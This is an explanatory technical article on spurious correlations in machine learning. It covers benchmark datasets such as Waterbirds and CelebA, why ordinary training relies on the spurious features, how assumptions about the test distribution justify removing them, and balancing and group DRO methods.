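# Removing spurious correlations with and without knowledge of the test distribution

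## What a spurious correlation is and what may be known about the test data

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the label (the answer the model should give) that holds in the training data but may fail where people use the model. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes neural networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens in the scans from different hospitals rather than on signs of the disease. Such a network can score well in testing and then fail at a new hospital. Researchers have proposed many remedies, which differ in how much a developer must know beforehand about the data the model will be used on.

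A simpler case is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. In its training photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The bird is the core feature, a property whose relation to the label should hold wherever people use the model. The background is the spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label may change in use. The training distribution is the probability distribution that produces the training examples, and the test distribution is the one that produces the examples met in use. A model that relies on the background makes few mistakes if the two distributions are the same, but if users send in photographs of ducks on lawns, it will classify them as landbirds.

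*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Calling a correlation spurious therefore involves a forecast, and the best predictor depends on the test distribution. In their formal definition, Ye and colleagues describe the spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. This can only be a claim about causes, because the attribute predicts the label very well in the training data.

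Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the bird example into a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of the photographs in one collection and pasted them onto scenes from another: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, all other species as landbirds. In the training set 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds a land background. The examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature form a group, and a group label is an annotation that says to which group an example belongs. *ExMap* (2024) gives the sizes of the four groups among the 4,795 training images:

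| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

### Why ordinary training picks up the background

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training examples with inputs x and labels y, and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ERM looks for the model f with the smallest average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

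This formula does not depend on which feature f uses. A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images correctly, or 95%. To get the remaining 5% right, it would have to learn what waterbirds look like across many species and poses, and only 240 images contribute to the loss in a way that favors learning this. Ye and colleagues state the general rule that when the label and the spurious attribute are strongly correlated and the attribute is easier to learn, an ERM model will prioritize the attribute.

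Sagawa and colleagues' experiments fit that account. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with ERM and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, the network scored 93.8% on average on the test images but 6.7% on its worst group, close to what it would score by using the background alone. Class imbalance may explain part of the low score, since waterbirds are also the rarer class. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including birds on mismatched backgrounds, but still reached only 60.0% on the worst group at test time. It fitted the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, apparently in large part by memorising them, so the low test score does not come from a failure to fit them.

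### Why average accuracy does not reveal it

The usual check on a model is to hold back part of the training data and measure accuracy there. If p is the share of each group g in that data, average accuracy is

$$\sum_{g} p_g \cdot \mathrm{acc}_g(f)$$

while worst-group accuracy is the smallest of the acc values, whatever the group's share. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training distribution. A model that gets 40% of them wrong loses about half a point of average accuracy, and indeed the network with 60.0% on its worst group scored 97.3% on average.

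Measuring accuracy separately for each group helps only if each group has enough examples. Sagawa and colleagues set aside a fifth of the original training photographs for validation, some 1,200 images. With the training proportions, about 14 of these would have shown a waterbird on land, and each image would have changed that group's accuracy by seven percentage points. They instead balanced the validation and test sets so that half the birds in each class have a land background and half a water background. They acknowledge that a validation set in a typical application would be a random part of the training data, unlike theirs. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which presents a method that trains without group labels, uses the same splits, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) pools the balanced validation and test images into a target set of 6,993.

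Shuffling data across the training and test sets makes spurious correlations harder to detect. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic image dataset, came from different writers under different conditions, and that its makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be similar. This hid which correlations held for some writers but not for others. A test set made this way has the same correlations as the training set, including the spurious ones.

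Some algorithms try to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels for that data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current ones fail on datasets whose subpopulations involve a strong spurious correlation. The five algorithms it tested on subpopulations formed by category alone did not fail in this way.

### CelebA and Coloured MNIST

Two more datasets recur throughout the literature. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces with annotated attributes. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Of the 162,770 training images the smallest group is blond men, and *ExMap* again has all four counts:

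| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Dark hair | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond hair | 22,880 | 1,387 |

The correlation is lopsided, since about 94% of the blond faces belong to women but the dark-haired ones divide almost evenly. Only 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender alone would never justify the answer "blond", but being a man is strong evidence against it. An ERM network scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Here the researchers could not create extra examples of the rare group, so they kept the official splits. The validation and test splits hold 19,867 and 19,962 images, according to *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations.

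Neither Waterbirds nor CelebA isolates the spurious correlation perfectly, because both also have class imbalance, where one label is rarer than another. In the training data, 23% of the birds are waterbirds and 15% of the faces are blond. *Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes class imbalance from spurious correlation and notes that real datasets often mix several kinds of shift. When a method improves worst-group accuracy on these two datasets, part of the gain may come from handling the rare class better.

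Spurious correlations also occur in text. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction. In Sagawa and colleagues' smallest group, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation.

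Arjovsky and colleagues made Coloured MNIST by giving the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipping a quarter of the labels at random, so that a model that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green to match its final label, except for 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in a second and 90% in the test environment. An environment is a subset of data collected under one set of conditions. A model that used only colour would score 80% and 90% in the two training environments and 10% in the test. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, while a network given only grey images scored 73.0% in the test.

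ERM fails on Coloured MNIST for a different reason than on Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, species fully determines the label, so a model that used only the bird could also reach zero training loss, but ERM relies on the background because it is easier to learn. In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label better than digit shape does on the training distribution, so more data of the same kind or a better optimiser would not stop ERM from relying on colour.

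### Incomplete and complete correlations

All the correlations above are incomplete, meaning that the training data contains exceptions. These exceptions are disambiguating data, examples on which the core and spurious features indicate different labels. Without its 240 exceptions, Waterbirds would have a complete correlation. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background would then give every training image the same label, so comparing their training losses could not distinguish them.

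*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) builds versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in which the spurious correlation is complete, and describes earlier methods as designed for milder correlations. Definitions in the field also tend to assume that the correlation has exceptions. For example, Ye and colleagues define a spurious correlation so that the attribute occurs with more than one label in the training set, which excludes complete correlations.

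Correlations in natural data can be nearly complete. *SwordBench* reports that 99.96% of the 6,642 CelebA training images tagged with a moustache show men, which leaves about three exceptions. The correlation is technically incomplete, but it is hard to see what a method could learn from three images, some of which may be mislabelled.

### What a developer may know

Beyond the labelled training examples themselves, a developer may have any of several kinds of knowledge:

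- Labelled test data are examples with correct labels from the test distribution, such as bird photographs that an expert has identified at the site where the model will run.
- Group labels in training tell the developer, for every training image, which bird it shows and on which background.
- Group labels for validation only give the same information about a smaller held-out set, which the developer uses to choose between models.
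- With several environments, the training data comes in known subsets, such as one per hospital, though nobody has annotated the spurious feature.
- Unlabelled test inputs are photographs from the new site before anyone has identified the birds.
- A developer may know the name of the spurious feature ("it is the background") and have no annotations of it.
- Finally, there may be no further knowledge at all, only one pooled training set.

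Descriptions of methods often conflate knowledge of group labels with access to test data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) separates methods that require group annotation from methods that use no group information, and includes in the second class a family that relies on additional unlabelled data. That is correct with respect to group labels, but a method that doesn't need them can still need photographs from the new site.

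In the known-test setting, the developer has labelled data from the test distribution, or data balanced to stand in for it, and can use it for training or for model selection (choosing hyperparameters, the stopping point and the final model by a score on held-out data). If every group has examples, a developer with group labels can create the balanced data by selecting or weighting images until the background no longer predicts the label. Group labels on the validation set alone are enough, because the developer can use them to choose the final model. Having a validation set does not by itself mean that the test distribution is known. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) notes that the group proportions in a validation set may match those of the training data, those of the test data, or neither.

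In the unknown-shift setting, no such labelled data exists, and nobody knows how the test distribution will differ. This applies whether a developer has one pooled training set or data from several environments, which show how the data has varied so far but not how it will vary next. Two cases fall between the settings. A developer may know only which feature is spurious, and therefore what may change, but have no labelled example of the change. Or a developer may have unlabelled test inputs, which can show that the new photographs contain more lawns but not which birds are standing on them.

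Two older terms, domain adaptation and domain generalisation, classify methods by their access to test inputs. "Domain" means much the same as "environment". In domain adaptation, training may use inputs from the test domain, usually without labels, though some writers also use the term when labels are available. In domain generalisation, training uses only labelled data from one or more training domains. Waterbirds can serve for either kind of study or for neither, depending on how the researcher uses the validation images. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, for example, uses the validation sets of its benchmarks as unlabelled data from the test domain.

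Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, observe that Waterbirds and CelebA contain no unseen test domain. All four groups in each dataset occur in training, and only their proportions change at test time. They count Coloured MNIST as a domain generalisation problem, although its training data also contains every pairing of colour and label, because its test environment reverses the correlation between the two. In one version of their own dataset of generated dog pictures, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. At test time, each breed always appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training.

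*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) says that a method without data from the test domain must assume some statistical regularity that the training and test domains share, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume. The missing data also complicates the choice of hyperparameters, because no validation set follows the test distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a domain generalisation method incomplete unless it includes a rule for model selection.

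## Why a feature is spurious only relative to a set of test distributions

Coloured MNIST has only two relevant features, shape and colour, and a short calculation gives the best use of each. Suppose the two labels are equally common and a digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in every distribution. Its colour agrees with the label at a rate r, which may differ between training and use. Suppose also that shape and colour are independent given the label, so colour is equally likely to indicate the wrong label whether or not shape does.

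### When a model should use colour

When shape and colour indicate the same label, the odds that this label is right are 0.75r to 0.25(1 − r), so a model should give it whenever r is above 0.25. When they indicate different labels, the odds in favour of shape are 0.75(1 − r) to 0.25r, so the model should follow shape whenever r is below 0.75. The best rule is therefore to follow shape if r lies between 0.25 and 0.75, colour if r is higher, and the opposite of colour if r is lower. Its accuracy is

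$$\max(0.75,\; r,\; 1-r)$$

| Rate at which colour agrees with the label | Follow shape | Follow colour | Follow the opposite of colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 75% | 90% | 10% |
| r = 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| r = 0.1 | 75% | 10% | 90% |
| Worst case, r anywhere from 0.8 to 1 | 75% | 80% | 0% |
| Worst case, r anywhere from 0 to 1 | 75% | 0% | 0% |

If r is 0.9 in deployment, making the model ignore colour lowers its accuracy by 15 points. If r is 0.1, a model that ignores colour is far more accurate than one that follows it, but still 15 points less accurate than one that uses the reversed correlation.

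A developer who doesn't know r has to pick one rule for a range of values. That range defines the uncertainty set, which is the set of test distributions a method should protect against. If r can be anything, following shape guarantees 75% accuracy, and no rule can guarantee more, because no rule exceeds 75% at r = 0.5. If r stays between 0.8 and 1, following colour guarantees higher accuracy. If the range starts at 0.7 instead, following shape is better, even though the training data may be the same in both cases.

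Colour can be highly informative in every possible test distribution and still be worth ignoring. Suppose r will be either 0.1 or 0.9. The accuracy of any fixed rule changes linearly with r, so its average over the two cases equals its accuracy at r = 0.5, which is at most 75%. Ignoring colour therefore gives the highest worst-case accuracy, unless the developer can find out which case holds, for instance by estimating r from unlabelled images.

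Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the criterion. A developer who assigns a 90% probability to r = 0.9 and 10% to r = 0.1, and who cares about average accuracy, should use colour, which is 82% accurate on average.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) compares a shape-only model on this dataset with an oracle that makes the best use of colour in each test distribution. It calls a feature stable if the probability of each label given the feature is the same in every environment, and unstable otherwise. Whether a feature is stable therefore depends on which environments are included. Colour is unstable over a set of environments in which r varies, but stable over a set in which r is always 0.9.

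Trained networks behave much as the calculation predicts. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, varied the correlation between colour and label in the test data of Coloured MNIST. The ERM model got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while models trained to ignore colour performed about equally well at every correlation tested. Models that adapted their use of colour to the test data did best when the correlation was strong in either direction, so their performance plotted against the correlation is U-shaped.

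Sun and colleagues also give a medical reason to keep such features. A diagnosis should take into account how common the disease is among patients of a certain background, even though this doesn't affect how the disease looks. If a test is right for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, a positive result means a 90% chance of disease when half the patients have it, but about an 8% chance when one in a hundred does. A model that can infer a patient's background from a scan can use that background to adjust its diagnosis in the same way, if the prevalence it has learned is right for the hospital where it runs.

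### Removal as a bet on an uncertainty set

Every removal method assumes something about the test distribution. A model's accuracy in use depends on that distribution, and whether a model that ignores a feature beats one that uses it depends on how the feature relates to the label there. The training data show this relation only for the training distribution. A developer who removes the feature is therefore assuming that the test distribution belongs to a set on which removal improves accuracy.

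A developer can make this assumption about the test distribution without having seen any test data. For example, they might assume that colour may change in any way but shape will still predict the label correctly 75% of the time.

A developer can't protect against every possible test distribution and has to assume that something stays fixed. If the accuracy of shape can also take any value, the uncertainty set includes the case in which shape and colour are each right half the time, and no rule does better than random guessing in that case.

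For linear regression with inputs X and target Y, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, write the bet as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{b}\;\max_{F\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}_F\big[(Y-X^{\top}b)^2\big]$$

Here b is the vector of weights and 𝓕 is the uncertainty set. If 𝓕 contains only the training distribution, the solution is ordinary least squares, the linear version of ERM. If 𝓕 contains every distribution that arbitrary interventions on the inputs could produce, the solution uses only the causes of Y, each weighted by its causal effect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider the second choice too conservative for most purposes because real changes are seldom arbitrarily large.

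Their own method lies in between. It needs an "anchor", a variable such as location or laboratory batch that records the source of differences within the training data. The method splits the model's errors into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, then multiplies the squared size of the predictable part by γ. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. Larger values protect against larger shifts of the kind the anchor has already caused, so a developer states how far the test data may shift by choosing γ.

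Some proofs that removal helps also depend on an assumption of this kind. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns models that choose a solver for each problem, splits the squared error in deployment into two parts: the error the model would have if its output were averaged over the spurious feature, and the variation in its output that the feature causes. The second part is never negative, so removing the feature cannot increase this error if the split is valid. The split is valid only if, in deployment, the feature is unrelated to the right answer once the core features are given, which in the digit example means r = 0.5 exactly.

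### How removal can raise error when the core features suffice

Colour is worth keeping in the digit example partly because shape indicates the wrong label a quarter of the time. But removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features determine the label completely. Khani and Liang (2020) show this even for linear models without noise in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*.

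Khani and Liang define the target as y = θ\*·z and the spurious feature as s = β\*·z, where z is the list of core features. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Of these, they study the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, because earlier work found that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends towards it. They compare a core model, which receives only z, with a full model, which receives z and s.

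Their simplest example has two core features, with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. The core model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, because z₂ is 0 in the training example. The full model can fit the example with smaller weights, 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. Since s = z₁ + αz₂, the full model predicts 2z₁ + αz₂.

The true weight on z₂ is 2, so removing s raises the error if α is between 0 and 4 and lowers it if α is outside that range. At α = 2, the full model has no error on z₂, even though z₂ did not vary in the training data. At α = −2, its error on z₂ is twice that of the core model.

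For the general case, let t and b be the parts of θ\* and β\* that lie in directions the training data do not cover. Let w be the weight that the full model gives to s, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the core features in the test data. Khani and Liang's condition for removal to raise the error amounts to

$$w^2\, b^{\top}\Sigma\, b \;<\; 2w\, b^{\top}\Sigma\, t$$

The weight w depends on the core features in the training data, and Σ depends on the core features in the test data. Two trained models can therefore rank in opposite orders on different groups of test examples.

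Balancing the data doesn't remove this dependence. Khani and Liang prove that the full model can have lower error than the core model even when s and y are independent in both the training and test data. They construct two test sets with identical values of s and y, but the full model does better on one and the core model does better on the other. A developer who knows only how often each label occurs with each value of the spurious feature therefore cannot tell which model will do better.

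The core model is guaranteed to have the lower worst-case error only under a different uncertainty set, in which an opponent may replace s in each test example with any value in its possible range.

Khani and Liang also trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether a person wears lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The full model received the photograph and the earrings annotation, and the core model only the photograph. These are their average accuracies over 50 runs:

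| | Share of images | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All images | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature lowered overall accuracy by a point but raised it by 26 points for people who wear only earrings. If the test population had equal numbers of each of the four groups, the same accuracies would average 73.3% for the full model and 77.6% for the core model, so the ranking would reverse.

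These experiments are limited evidence about removal in general. The core model's photographs still showed earrings, so it lost an annotation rather than all information about them. In a similar experiment with pairs of digits, the gap between the models shrank as the number of training examples grew, as the theory predicts. When the core model learned from 50,000 unlabelled photographs from the same collection, using labels assigned by the full model, it recovered most of the lost accuracy and reached 83.2%.

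### The causal definition

Under a causal definition, a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the label. This definition seems to avoid any reference to test data. Changing a digit's color, for example, doesn't turn a 3 into a 7, whatever images the model is later tested on.

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed publications on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found that very few used causal theory. The most common idea, in 44% of the sample, was that models should use only correlations that generalise to unseen data. Others were that a correlation should be relevant to the task (36%), not be harmful (28%) or be one that a human would use (18%). Some papers combined several of these ideas.

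The harm a feature causes can justify removing it even when removal lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that rules on equal treatment may forbid a model to rely on demographic features. In that case the developer accepts the lower accuracy and doesn't need assumptions about the test distribution to justify the removal.

Causal definitions also differ from one another. Lynch and colleagues start from features that often occur with a class but neither cause it nor are caused by it. This excludes colour in Coloured MNIST, which the label causes, and the symptoms of a disease, which the disease causes. But if a feature is spurious whenever changing it would not change the label, both count as spurious, since covering a rash with make-up does not cure the disease.

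What the causal approach guarantees is a bound on error in the worst case. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state it as follows, where f_causal is the predictor that uses the direct causes of the label, ℓ is the loss and 𝒬 is the set of distributions that interventions on the inputs can produce:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(Y,f_{\text{causal}}(X))\big]\;\le\;\min_{f}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(Y,f(X))\big]$$

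The bound holds if the inputs include every direct cause of the label, if the process that produces the label from its causes stays the same, and if the test distribution belongs to 𝒬. The last two conditions are assumptions about the test data. So the causal definition classifies features without reference to the test distribution, but using it to make a claim about accuracy requires an uncertainty set. Even then, another predictor may do much better on the test distribution that occurs.

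Nastl and Hardt tested causal features on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that almost certainly influence the target. In all 16, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, both in the training domain and in a new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain. Adding features that the target causes, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, improved accuracy in new domains.

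The selection of causal features was strict, which probably explains part of the gap. For hospital mortality, for example, 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal, so the causal models had far less information. A broader selection of "arguably causal" features did better than the strict one, but it did not beat using all the features.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that these datasets barely test the theory. They re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps and found that many non-causal features had almost the same relation to the target in both domains. The relation changed most for several features labelled causal, which suggests wrong labels or unmeasured common causes.

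They then built an artificial dataset with y = ax + s b·r + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. Linear regression on all features did better when s remained 1 in the test data, and regression on x alone did better when s became −1. If x and r are independent and average zero, the two models have equal expected error at s = 0.5, so dropping r reduces the expected error only if the non-causal relation loses more than half its strength.

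This reply is a convincing explanation of Nastl and Hardt's results. It also supports the main point, because a developer has to know which relations will shift, and by how much, before accuracy can be a reason to choose causal selection.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) illustrates the difficulty with skin cancer. A model can use two causes of the disease and two symptoms, and it will be applied to a population with a different skin tone, which changes how one of the symptoms appears. Nobody knows whether the other symptom changes too. If it does, only the causes are safe to use. If it doesn't, a model that uses the causes and this symptom is just as stable and may be more accurate. A causal graph helps to decide which features to use, but here the graph alone doesn't show which of these two sets is right.

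Labelled test data can be used to choose between the candidates if they differ enough. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that the number of labelled test examples needed is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidates. With fewer examples, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, however much training data it has.

### Why inputs and labels are not enough

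Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that no algorithm can, in general, identify the core features from the training data alone. They consider families of distributions that share the relation between the label and the core features and differ only in how the spurious feature depends on the label. For any learning algorithm, there is such a family in which one predictor reaches 90% accuracy on every member, but the algorithm, trained on inputs and labels from one member, reaches at most 50% on some other member.

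The proof uses two families of distributions that share one member, at least in its inputs and labels. No model can exceed 50% on every member of both families. If the training data come from the shared member, the algorithm cannot determine which family applies, and any model it returns will score 50% or less on some member of one of them.

Suppose shape and colour each agree with the label 90% of the time in training, independently given the label. In one family of test distributions, shape still agrees with the label 90% of the time, but colour may agree at any rate. In the other family, the roles are reversed. A classifier that follows shape is 90% accurate throughout the first family, but its accuracy falls to 0% at one extreme of the second. The training data are identical in both cases, so collecting more would not help determine which feature is spurious.

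The theorem doesn't show that ordinary algorithms fail on most natural data, because an algorithm may happen to favor the core feature. Its success then depends on an inductive bias that the training data could not justify, and anyone who relies on the algorithm is assuming that this bias suits the task.

The additional knowledge can be group labels, data from several environments, or an assumption about training. *Just Train Twice*, for example, assumes that the examples an ERM model misclassifies are mostly those for which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

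Puli and colleagues use knowledge of the core feature instead. They cut each Waterbirds image into small patches and shuffle them, which destroys the bird's shape but keeps much of the background. A model trained on the shuffled images has to rely mostly on the background, so its predictions show how strongly the background indicates each label. They then train a second model on the original images, weighting the images to cancel this correlation.

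They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of the training birds had a matching background and the relation was reversed in the test data. ERM scored 68.0%, the method with shuffled patches scored 86.9%, and the same method with true background labels scored 87.2%. The developer needed no background labels to train the model, but had to know that a bird's shape matters and that shuffling would destroy it. The researchers also chose the settings using validation data weighted to make background and label independent.

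Methods that need no annotation still require the developer to judge which correlations to remove. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for a spurious factor in the change that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) makes to a model's weights. It guarantees nothing if its assumptions fail, for instance if the correlation between the factor and the task is natural. In practice, the developer computes the main directions of the weight change, inspects them, and uses knowledge of the subject to decide whether any represents a correlation worth removing.

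## Methods that train on group labels or balanced data

### Equal group sizes

If every training image has a group label, a developer can make the background useless as a predictor by giving all four groups equal influence on training. Half of the birds on each background are then waterbirds, so a model that used only the background would be right half the time.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of balancing the groups. Subsampling keeps all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each other group, then runs ERM on the remaining images. This keeps 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds (56 per group) and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Reweighting keeps every image but draws them with unequal probabilities, so that each group fills a quarter of a training batch on average. In Waterbirds,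 each image of a waterbird on land is then drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

They fine-tuned ResNet50 on both datasets and, for every method, chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. They also tried equalising only the classes, which needs no group labels in training. These are the worst-group accuracies on the test images, averaged over five runs:

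| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Reweighting to equal classes | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Reweighting to equal groups | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 89.1% | 85.6% |

On CelebA, balancing the classes alone gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.6 for reweighting the groups. This fits the suspicion that some of the benefit comes from handling the rare class better. However, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which for ERM on CelebA had a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

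Discarding 95% of Waterbirds does no harm, partly because reweighting loses its effect when a model fits its training data perfectly. For example, if a straight boundary can separate the training classes, logistic regression without regularisation (anything that limits how closely a model fits its training data) converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest to this boundary determine where it lies, so removing some of them can move it, but giving examples more weight does not.

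Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks, which aren't linear. When they allowed only weakly regularised models, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 12 points for reweighting and by 1.5 points for subsampling.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for maximum-margin classifiers. If extreme feature values are fairly common, cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst-group error. A large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, so it pushes the boundary towards the small group. Making the groups equal in size removes this shift.

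### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights needn't be the right weights, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training according to the losses. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g of a model with parameters θ, the objective is

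$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g} q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

where q is a list of non-negative group weights that add up to 1. The algorithm starts from some q and repeats four steps:

1. Take a training example from some group g and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
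4. Update θ with an ordinary gradient step, multiplied by q_g.

If all four weights are 0.25 and η is 0.1, a waterbird on land with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight to 0.289, while a landbird on land with a loss of 0.1 raises its group's weight only to 0.252. A group whose loss stays high therefore gains weight until the gradient steps lower its loss.

For convex losses, some fixed set of weights leads to the min-max solution, but finding those weights requires solving the min-max problem itself. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points and one parameter in which the min-max solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

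The new objective was not enough by itself. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so it is close to optimal for ERM and for group DRO alike. The researchers therefore also tried a strong penalty on large weights and, separately, stopping after a single pass through the data. Worst-group accuracy on the test images was as follows:

| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
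|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, long training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Best settings from a wider search | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |

A strongly regularised network can't fit every training example. Under ERM, most of its errors fall in the small groups, which contribute little to the average loss. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly across groups.

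Even then, accuracy for the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. This raised worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. All of these runs used a group label for every training image (4,795 on Waterbirds and 162,770 on CelebA), plus the labels on the validation images.

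Whether group DRO is better than simple balancing depends on the dataset. In the same wider search, reweighting reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. With group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues got 87.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA, which was too close to their own balancing results to show which method is better.

On MultiNLI, group DRO outperformed reweighting in both studies. It scored about 78%, while reweighting scored 64.8% in one study, below ERM, and 69.6% in the other. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier must learn other features anyway and full balancing does more harm than good. Subsampling would leave only 9,126 of 206,175 examples.

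### What minimising the worst group's loss guarantees

Suppose that in use the same groups occur in different proportions q. The model's expected loss is then the weighted average of its group losses. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the worst group has all the weight. The largest group loss is therefore also the largest loss over all mixtures of the groups. This gives the uncertainty set of group DRO, where P_g is the distribution of examples within group g:

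$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g} q_g=1\Big\}$$

Take two invented bird classifiers. Classifier A relies heavily on the background and classifier B mostly on the bird. The upper half of the table gives their error rates in the four groups, and the lower half gives the error rates that follow for several test distributions:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
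| Landbird on land | 1% | 5% |
| Landbird on water | 30% | 9% |
| Waterbird on land | 40% | 10% |
| Waterbird on water | 4% | 6% |
| **Groups as in the Waterbirds training set** | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| **Four equal groups** | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| **Backgrounds swapped within each class** | 30.8% | 9.0% |
| **Worst mixture of any kind** | 40% | 10% |

If error is the loss, ERM picks A and group DRO picks B. No change in the group proportions can raise B's error above 10%.

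Reweighting and subsampling minimise the loss for only one mixture in this set, the one with four equal groups. This still gives a weak bound on the error for the other mixtures, because the error in any one group can be at most four times the balanced average. For example, a balanced error of 7.5% could mean an error of 30% in one group.

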